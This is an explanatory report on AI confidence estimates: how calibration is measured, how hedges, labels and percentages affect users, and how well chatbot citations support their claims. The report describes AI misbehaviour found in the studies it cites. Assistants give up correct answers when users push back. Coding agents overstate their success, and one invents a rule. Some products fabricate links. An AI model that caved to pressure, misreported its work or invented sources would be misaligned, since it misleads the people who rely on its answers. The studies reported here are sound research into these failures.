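|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
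| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining both signals over two attempts worked better than using either one over eight, with about a quarter of the computation. This is the most practical result in the research on confidence estimates, though it may not hold for the strongest models. The gains vary by subject. On law questions, a single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.574, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the combined method with eight attempts reached only 0.681.

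Agreement between a model's repeated answers doesn't show that they are right if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how common that can be. It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made by changing details like names or layout. Each of 18 models tried every question six times, without tools.

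The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it attempted each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

That drop is smaller than it would be if errors were random, because they cluster on particular questions. A model that was right 97% of the time on independent tries would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Asking those questions again may not reveal the error, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time.

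Asking the same question again seems to expose a smaller share of errors in the strongest model. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, so when it got a question wrong once, it nearly always got it wrong all four times. For GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, the figures were 74.8% and 85.4%, so many of its errors would show up as disagreement between its answers. If this pattern holds elsewhere, asking again will become a less useful check as models improve.

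Changing the question may expose more errors. When one of the top 12 models failed within a family of four versions, it usually failed on only one and solved the other three every time. A product can't simply compare answers across these versions, because some have different right answers, but it could vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the name of a server, and compare the answers.

These error rates don't carry over to technical advice in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. These figures don't measure discrimination, because Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in right answers. Anthropic's models may be better at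 recognizing their errors, or they may simply hedge more often.

### A second model or a search

A product can also have something other than the original model check the answer. It can split the answer into separate claims and ask a second model whether each is true, or it can search for documents on each claim and have a model compare them with the claim. Both methods take longer than asking for a number, and a strict checker will also flag some correct answers.

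A second model helps most if it fails on different questions from the first. Sánchez found that the six companies' models tended to fail on the same ones. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they succeed and fail together. When at least one model got a question wrong, at least four did 47% of the time. With the corrected grading, these figures fell to 0.21 and 14%. The size of the overlap is therefore very uncertain, but using a checker from a different company does not make its errors independent.

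A search can find facts that neither model has. But it may also return the wrong document or one that doesn't apply, such as Docker's current documentation when the server runs an old version, and the check would then raise confidence in a wrong answer.

### Confidence in code

People can easily confuse three probabilities about code: that a given token comes next, that the whole program works, and that a programmer will edit a given line.

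Suppose the administrator asks for a script that deletes old backups, and it contains this line:

`find /backups -type f -mtime +30 -delete`

Suppose a script uses `+30` to delete backups last changed more than 30 days ago. With `-30` instead, it deletes the recent backups and keeps the old ones. If the script has 200 tokens, and the model gives the plus sign a probability of 50% and each of the other tokens 99.9%, the average is still 99.7%. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this problem "token fragility" and proposes averaging only the few most uncertain tokens, so that the high probabilities of the rest don't hide a likely error.

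Token probabilities can still show where to look for errors. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) reports earlier research in which tokens with high uncertainty were much more likely to be wrong. Highlighting the plus sign would help the administrator. But a program can consist entirely of likely tokens and still do the wrong thing, for example by searching a folder that this server doesn't use for backups.

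The chance that a programmer will edit a line is also different from the chance that the line is wrong. Programmers rewrite working code to match their team's style, and they leave faulty code alone when they don't notice the fault. A product that learned from past edits might highlight a clumsy variable name but miss `-30`, which looks normal.

Running the program gives better evidence than any of these probabilities, because it shows what the code does. The administrator could create a test folder with some files dated last week and others dated last year, run the script, and see which remain. If last week's files are gone, the script is wrong, whatever the model's confidence.

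When there is no test, a product can compare several versions of a program. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) describes a method that has a model write several versions, runs them on the same inputs, and measures how far their results differ. Two versions that disagree about one file are less worrying than two that delete opposite halves of the folder. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, and on several models, including Claude Opus 4.5, it outperformed earlier methods based on repeated sampling. Like any measure of agreement, it misses a mistake that all the versions share.

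Asking an AI agent how well the work went is much less reliable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates of success on coding tasks with their actual success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All the agents overestimated their success, whether they judged before or after the work, and even when the review was adversarial. In an example from the paper, the estimate rises from 72% before any code exists to 78% halfway through.

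Tests can also miss mistakes, because a program can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on tasks in business management software. The system raised an error for a misspelled field name but not for a bad business decision, and the agent almost always reported success. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code that followed it. A test of the backup script therefore has to check which files are left, and someone has to know which files should be left.

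Tests also take time and need a safe place to run. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five ways of estimating uncertainty in code, in search of an easier substitute. Estimates from a single pass through the model correlated only weakly with correctness, and stated confidence was unreliable for small models. These estimates may be good enough to decide which suggestions to test first, but they are a poor reason to skip testing a script that deletes files.

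### What happens when the user objects

Users often check an answer by asking "Are you sure?" or saying that they think it is wrong. The UNESCO and University College London report, released in November 2026, suggests that assistants give way to these challenges even when they are right, so giving way may not mean that an assistant had been unsure.

The researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. According to Global Issues, every model changed some correct answers, and about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed. Some models eventually endorsed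 the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

The effect probably varies a great deal between products. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that the report gives no results by model for this experiment, and describes an informal repeat with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Claude and Gemini called the claims false in every reply. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection, which is when most of the changes in the larger study happened. Nine conversations per product are too few to rank the products, but they suggest that some current assistants keep to a correct answer after a first objection.

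When an assistant gives technical advice, a mistaken user can talk it out of a correct warning. Suppose the assistant says that the Docker command may delete the customer database, and the administrator replies, "I've run this for years, it never touches named volumes." If the assistant then agrees, the administrator may take that as confirmation that the command is safe, although the only new information was the administrator's belief. It is safer to open a new conversation and ask which volumes the command deletes on that version of Docker, without suggesting an answer.

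## How people respond when doubt is shown

An assistant that can tell when it is likely to be wrong still has to communicate that to the user. An administrator who sees "Confidence: medium" under a deletion command may ignore the label, reject a good command because of it, or look up which volumes the command deletes. Researchers have measured the effect of such signals by asking people what they think of an answer, counting how often they agree with the assistant, and counting how often they decide correctly. A signal can make people think less of an assistant, or agree with it less often, without helping them make better decisions.

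### Hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured all three. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could also search the web.

One of the groups with AI saw plain answers. In the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

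| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges made people agree with the system less, decide correctly more often and want to use it less. All three differences were statistically significant, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. This doesn't show that only first-person hedges work, because when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds directly, the only significant difference was in how much people wanted to use the system.

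The hedges appeared on answers at random, so they didn't show which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more cautious, which makes sense when a system is wrong half the time, though the people without AI did best.

An exploratory analysis shows what a hedge did to individual answers. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong answer raised the share of correct decisions from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If a hedged answer has a probability *p* of being right, the hedge improves decisions on average when

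8.4 × (1 − *p*) > 3.0 × *p*,

which is true when *p* is below about 74%. Impersonal hedges put people off right answers more, and for them the limit is about 57%.

Hedges in real products are a little better targeted than that. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged their wrong answers a little over twice as often as their right ones. If an assistant with that ratio is right 80% of the time, about 64% of its hedged answers are right, so first-person hedges should help. If it is right 90% of the time, about 80% of its hedged answers are right, and the hedges cause slightly more bad decisions than they prevent. A more accurate assistant therefore has to hedge more selectively for its hedges to help.

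This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but in the disk example, accepting a wrong command is 12 times as bad as rejecting a right one. The limit then rises from 74% to 97%, and both assistants should hedge. These limits are rough because they come from eight medical questions and a few hundred crowd workers, but they show why a hedge that is right for a deletion command can be a nuisance in a question about syntax.

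The effect of a hedge also depends on why people think it is there. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer, for instance because it had found conflicting information, which is a good reason to check. A few thought the hedge was meant to avoid liability or "to appear more human", which gives them little reason to read it as a sign that the answer is doubtful.

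### Labels and percentages

A label or a percentage looks more exact than a hedge. In *When Should I Trust This?* (October 2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues tested labels and percentages on 5,151 adults in the United States who used AI at least monthly. Each person rated one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure.

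Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers advised watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Under the answer was one of these displays, or none at all:

- a label stating high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
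- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with a sentence in the answer that expressed high or low confidence

People rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Across the four displays that expressed confidence, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, which also averaged 3.77 and 3.62 respectively. The analysis found no sign that a confidence display affected ratings of right and wrong answers differently, so a high-confidence label made wrong answers look slightly more accurate too.

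The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. After that, the type of display no longer made a measurable difference to trust, while correctness made a difference of nearly two standard deviations. This is only weak evidence against confidence displays, because people who know whether an answer is right no longer need an estimate. The small effect before the reveal is more relevant, since the administrator has to decide before finding out.

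Even that effect may not carry over to real use. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that participants only judged a static image and had no decision to make. A person about to take the drug might give "30%" far more attention, or might be in a hurry and give it less. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether any of the displays would have prevented a wrong dose.

The study gives some evidence that false confidence damages trust. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when an answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it turned out to be wrong. The largest falls followed wrong answers shown with high confidence, perhaps partly because people trusted those answers more to begin with. In the eight interviews that preceded the experiment, people found a right answer with a low-confidence label confusing but acceptable. One said that a confident error would make them "very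 mad" and that they would probably stop using AI.

Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. That is sensible for a command that deletes data, but an assistant that understates its confidence everywhere gives people less reason to accept its good answers.

People who use these products regularly seem more forgiving than the experiment implies. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about false answers from ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight fall and 31% a large one. About one in nine described adjusting their trust to the stakes. One person said they would trust an answer completely when an error didn't matter, but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct.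 The results are self-reported, and some people apparently lost trust during the survey, when it showed them an example of a hallucination.

### What "85% confident" means to a reader

All eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the answer would mean. If a chatbot reported that it was "85% confident" in the command for the full disk, the administrator could interpret that in quite different ways.

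| Reading of "85% confident" | What the administrator might conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | There is a 15% chance of trouble, so check before deleting anything |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Most of the command is fine, but one part of it may be wrong |
| The answer matches its source to that degree | The documentation supports most of this |
| The assistant has already checked the answer | There is no need to check again |

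Only the reading in the top row matches what researchers mean by a calibrated confidence score. Several interviewees switched readings within the same conversation. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, since even a perfectly calibrated 85% would mislead someone who took it to mean "already checked".

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. In the large experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust of any display, significantly below labels. People may want a number but find it discouraging once they see it. Lower trust can be a good result, because the number is supposed to reduce trust in wrong answers.

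Stated preferences are also a poor guide to how people check a chatbot's answers. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, of whom 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health and 77% when it was unsure about legal matters. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to look the matter up online or review the sources the chatbot provided. This may be because people don't know where a confidence rating comes from, as some of the study's interviewees asked how the chatbot had arrived at its score and what it was based on.

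### Marking the doubtful part

A single score for the whole answer also doesn't show where the problem is, such as the `--volumes` option in the disk command. However, the largest experiment here to compare whole-answer scores with marking the doubtful part found little benefit from the marking.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. A control group saw only the answers. A second group also saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram that divided the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The fourth group saw the answer with its uncertain words shaded red.

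| | No display | One score | Diagram of arguments | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Decided correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed how often people decided correctly. Shading made people agree with the AI more, though a warning should do the opposite. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). The AI was right and wrong equally often, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Shading may have increased agreement because marking a few words makes all the unmarked ones look approved.

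The diagram had a different drawback, which was that people who saw it checked the answer less often. They clicked on a source in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web in 25%, compared with 34%. They agreed with the AI no more often than the control group did. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated studying the diagram as checking, although everything in it came from the same model as the answer. One participant saw no need to verify the answer because the tool had summarized "all key information".

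The comparison can't isolate the effect of detail, because the shading came from token probabilities, the other scores came from asking the model for its confidence, and the displays looked very different. The researchers also left the model's estimates uncorrected, including any overconfidence, to reflect current practice. Better estimates might have led to better decisions, but a company that shaded text red using a model's raw token probabilities would be doing much the same as this experiment did.

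An earlier experiment with code had a more encouraging result. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 30 programmers work with AI code completions under three conditions: no highlighting, highlighting of the tokens with the lowest probability, and highlighting of the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer was most likely to edit. Highlighting the predicted edits helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes, but highlighting low-probability tokens did not.

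The difference between the two experiments makes sense. A lay reader who sees red shading on a word in a medical answer learns that something may be wrong, but not what to do next. When the `+` in `-mtime +30` is highlighted, a programmer can look up that character, change it and test the result. But 30 people is a small sample, and speed and well-placed edits don't guarantee that the finished program works. The programmers asked for explanations of the highlights, to help them diagnose the underlying bug, and for control over how much doubt triggers one.

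### Removing the doubtful part

Some of those programmers also wondered why an AI that could identify its own likely mistakes was showing them at all. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested the effect of hiding doubtful content. Their participants were 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers worked. Each read four short biographies by ChatGPT and judged whether a statement about each person was true. In the biographies, 43% of the individual facts were wrong.

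| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful facts removed, with "[..]" in their place | 3.87 | 86% |
| Doubtful facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% |

The vague versions replaced a specific claim with a safer one, so "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants trusted the text more when doubtful facts were removed or made vague than in any other version, and they made significantly more correct judgements than when those facts were highlighted. They didn't find the shortened biographies significantly less complete. Highlighting doubtful facts led to the fewest correct judgements, though not significantly fewer than the unchanged text.

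This result is weaker evidence for hiding doubt than it looks. Human annotators had already identified the false facts, an advantage no product has, so the edited biographies were more accurate and deserved more trust. An assistant with an imperfect confidence score would delete some true facts and leave some false ones unmarked. The measure of correct judgements also favours the edited versions, because participants who had them sometimes judged a false statement that their biography no longer contained, which is easier to reject than one they had just read.

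Commands are harder to edit in this way than biographies because a shell can't run a vague option. The assistant can make a command safer by leaving out `--volumes`, but if it does so without saying so, the administrator may wonder why the disk is still nearly full and add the option back. The "[..]" in the edited biographies told readers that something was missing. For a command, a short note on what the assistant left out and why would be more useful than such a marker.

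### Getting people to check

Showing doubt is most useful if it leads people to verify the answer, but a conversational style may make them less likely to do so. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the assistant more credible when it was more conversational, even when the claim was absurd.

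Liao and Sundar also varied what appeared with the answer. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked the answer against evidence, and clicking it was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. A final group had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those for whom it was optional clicked it.

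That is a respectable share for an extra step, but people who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the button may not account for the whole effect. Every answer in the experiment was also false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the button would also make people doubt correct answers.

Records of real conversations suggest that the wording of an answer is only weakly connected to what people do next. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, drawn from two large public collections, and used a language model to sort the replies. Where the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer, while the rest carried on.

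Users asked for support and disputed answers slightly more often after uncertain wording than after other answers, and the increase was a little larger for requests for support. This difference between the two reactions was clearer in conversations that began with a request for technical help. In those conversations, compared with carrying on, users were 8% more likely to ask for support after an uncertain answer and 14% less likely to dispute it.

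These findings are correlations. Assistants probably hedge more on hard questions, which prompt more follow-ups whatever the wording. Biswas and Lin also couldn't see whether anyone opened a link, searched the web or tested a command. They counted asking the same assistant again as checking, but that is a weak test because assistants can back down from correct answers.

### Why few products show a number

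The best-known attempt to show doubt about particular statements was a feature of Google's Gemini, formerly Bard. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explained in October 2024 that users could click a button under an answer to compare its statements with Google Search. Microsoft's guidance page for designers, *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, presents the feature as an example of expressing uncertainty visually.

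| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that was probably similar to the statement |
| Orange | Search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There was too little information to judge, or the statement wasn't meant as fact |

The colours were easier to explain than a percentage because they showed the result of a search rather than the model's own confidence, but they were still easy to misread. A green sentence could be false, since a popular mistake also has plenty of similar content online. Orange could mean either that a page contradicted the sentence or that the search found no relevant page, though a contradicted command is much more alarming than one with no page about it. The feature also skipped code and some tables, so an administrator could have seen reassuring green sentences around a deletion command that the feature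 hadn't checked.

Google appears to have dropped the colours since then. The help page is now called *View related sources from Gemini Apps* and describes links to sources and related content. Google's help index lists no separate article on double-checking, although one heading still begins with "Double-check". Google's *Release Notes* (2026) record no such change between September 2025 and July 2026, so the date and reason are unclear.

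Hedging is still the signal of doubt that users see most often. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, 62% of the answers from xAI's chatbot Grok contained uncertain wording. Hedging that common can't do much to show users which answers need checking.

A percentage could in principle separate them, and there is some evidence that numbers help. Kim and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which people were better at classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions when they saw an AI system's numerical confidence. Chatbots seldom show a percentage beside an answer, and the experiments suggest several reasons why a company would hesitate to add one.

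The most basic problem with showing a numerical confidence score is that the number might be wrong. One leading model in Sánchez's audit stated near-certainty, and showing users that number would make overreliance worse. Even a corrected number might be wrong for a new kind of question, and users could then see exactly how far off it was. Confident errors already damage trust the most, even when users see only a label.

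Showing users a confidence score would also lose a company some of their goodwill. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges improved people's decisions but reduced their desire to use the system. In another, by Warren and colleagues, percentages lowered initial trust. The people who rate answers during training also tend to prefer confident ones. A product team that judges a display by users' satisfaction scores will probably reject it even if it improves their decisions.

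People can also misunderstand what a confidence score means. Warren and colleagues propose explaining what the score represents and how the system arrived at it. One way would be to replace "85% confident" with a count, such as "about 85 of the last 100 answers like this one were correct", which is much harder to misread as a claim that the assistant has checked this particular answer. To make that statement truthfully, a company needs a large set of similar answers that someone has marked right or wrong. It can collect these marked answers automatically for code that comes with tests. For drug doses or commands that people run on their own servers, it usually never learns what happened.

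## What citations prove and how readers use them

A citation can help readers even when the assistant's confidence estimates are poor, because they can check the claim against the cited page. But a link beside a sentence doesn't show that the page supports the sentence, or even that the assistant used the page to write it.

### How an assistant produces a citation

What a link guarantees depends on how the assistant produced it.

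| Method | What the reader can count on | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, then write | The page almost certainly exists, and the model received at least part of its text | The sentence may come from the model's training instead |
| Write first, then search for links | The page almost certainly exists and covers a similar subject | The page had no influence on the answer |
| Write the link from memory | Nothing | The page may not exist |
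| Copy exact passages, check them, then write | The passage is on the page, apart from small changes | The passage may be out of date or may not apply |

In most products, the assistant turns the question into search queries, adds text from the results to the model's input, and has the model write an answer with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, and the reader can't tell which sentences came from the search results and which came from training.

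In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimated how often web pages support the claims in AI answers. They used conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with tests of the same companies' models. They split answers into single claims and had language models compare each claim with the pages involved. The link right after a claim supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the product, and other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of the pages.

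The unsupported claims were also less accurate. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 on a factuality scale that goes up to 5, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the link beside them. Claims that matched an uncited page averaged 3.33, nearly as accurate as the properly cited ones. A reader can't tell these claims from the unsupported ones, because neither kind has a link that supports it.

Searching doesn't guarantee a better answer either. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. On the prompts where each model searched, searching raised GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. The graders were language models that came within one point of human ratings only 67% to 77% of the time, so Claude's small drop may mean little.

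Some products write the answer first and then search for related pages, as Google's former double-check feature did for Gemini. This search can catch an error if it finds a page that contradicts the answer. But if the product searches only for something to cite, it will tend to find pages that support the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

Links and references that a model writes from memory are the least reliable. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested four older models by asking them for academic references without letting them search, then looking for the references in two databases. At most 47.5% of any model's references could be confirmed to exist. Many of the others couldn't be resolved automatically, but a check of 100 references suggested that a substantial share of the unresolved ones were invented. This problem is rare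 in products that search. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of the links in their data were hallucinated.

The strictest method is to copy passages from documents and check the copies before writing the answer. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, describe a system of this kind at Bloomberg, the financial information company. An earlier assistant, which 55 users tried for a month, had invented plausible links and had cited real documents that didn't contain the claim. The new system works in four steps:

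1. It retrieves documents, and a model copies out the relevant passages word for word.
2. Ordinary software divides each passage into overlapping runs of five words and counts how many of them appear in the cited document.
3. If more than 70% of the runs match, the software keeps the passage. If fewer match, it keeps only the matching part. If none match, it looks for the passage in the other documents and corrects the link, or drops the passage.
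4. The model writes the answer from the remaining passages, and each link takes the reader to the highlighted words in the source.

Kabra and colleagues tested the system on about 500 real questions with two open models. When they only told the models to cite their sources, 31% of the smaller model's answers and 18% of the larger one's linked to a page the system had never retrieved. Asking for a citation after every sentence raised those figures to 54% and 23%. With the four-step check, no answers contained such links. A team that tells a model to cite more without checking the citations may therefore get more invented links.

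Even this check can miss a small change that matters. A 30-word passage contains 26 runs of five words. If the model writes "named" instead of "anonymous" in the middle of a passage about Docker volumes, five runs no longer match, but the other 21 (81%) still do, so the check accepts the passage. Requiring an exact match would be safer for commands and their options.

### Measuring citation support

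Two common measures of citation support are citation recall, the share of claims that their links support, and citation precision, the share of links that support the claim beside them. Suppose the assistant answers the disk question in three sentences, with links to two pages of Docker's documentation and a blog post.

| Sentence | Link | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "`docker system prune` removes stopped containers and unused networks." | Docker's page on the command | Yes |
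| "With `--volumes`, it also removes anonymous volumes but keeps named ones." | Docker's page on the command | Yes |
| (same sentence) | A blog post about Docker and disk space | No |
| "It is safe to run on your database server." | Docker's introduction to volumes | No |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four links support the sentence beside them, so precision is 50%.

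These figures can improve without the advice getting any better. If the assistant removes the two useless links, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 67%, but the most dangerous sentence is still there. The figures also depend on whether an auditor counts sentences or claims. The first two sentences make two claims each, so counting by claims, four out of five are supported and recall is 80%. Neither measure gives extra weight to the claim about the database server, which the administrator most needs to check.

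### Documentation for the wrong version

A cited page can also support a sentence that is false. Docker's current page fully supports the second sentence, which is false on an older installation. An auditor who compares the sentence only with the page would count it as a success. To find the error, somebody has to compare the version the page describes with the version on the server.

Documentation can also be out of date. *Context-as-AI-Service* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent reviewed the documentation comments in a 900-line source file. One comment used a method's old name. The agent didn't flag any existing comment as wrong when it had only the file and the code it directly depended on. When it could also retrieve evidence from the rest of the project, it found this error and three other problems.

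An assistant may also link to the right page after reading a faulty summary of it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, reports that automated summaries of the official documentation disagreed with the documentation, even on whether the commands `/sandbox` and `/workflows` and the option `--worktree` existed. The guide therefore relied on the original text.

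Other links match the topic but cover a different command. A page about `docker volume prune` looks relevant to a question about `docker system prune`, but the `-a` flag has a different effect in each. An administrator who looked up `-a` on that page would get accurate information about the wrong command.

Giving a model the right documentation helps, but the model may still misuse it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested code models on software libraries whose programming interfaces had changed. When the models were given only a description of the change, 75% of their outputs used the new interface, and 43% of those ran. Adding the documentation raised the figures to 93% and 66%. The models included older ones such as CodeLlama, so current assistants probably do better. Still, a correct link beside code does not show that the code runs.

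One remedy is to filter the documentation before writing. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a code generator that looks up official documentation for the libraries a task needs and discards outdated or incompatible references. For the disk question, the assistant would first have to find out which version the server runs. If it can't, it could put the version limit next to the link, for example "applies to Docker API 1.42 and later", so the administrator has something specific to check.

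### What the audits found

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the linked page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated, well above the figure from Amani and colleagues. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Those figures were calculated as if every linked page could be opened, so fabricated addresses would make the true figures lower.

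Finding the source of a direct quotation should be easy for a search tool. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported a test of this by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

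The tools were generally bad at declining when they couldn't answer accurately. They invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations. The test covered Grok-2 and other products that are now old, and it had them trace quotations, which is different from supporting advice. But it shows that a link can fail even when the right page is easy to find.

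A larger and more recent audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

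| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

11.0% of claims lacked proper support, or about 1.4 per overview. Some of these claims may have been supported by social media and video pages, which the audit couldn't read. Even if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would be about 5.3%.

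Health claims were among the best supported, at 94.8%. Yet Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much weaker support when they audited health overviews in September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the linked statements they could check, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no link made up 20.8% of all statements. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

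Harder questions probably explain only part of the gap between the two audits. Agnoli and colleagues found that support, before correction for their automatic checker's errors, fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The method of checking may matter more. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked each claim against the pages cited for it. The latter method is closer to the experience of a reader who opens only the nearest link.

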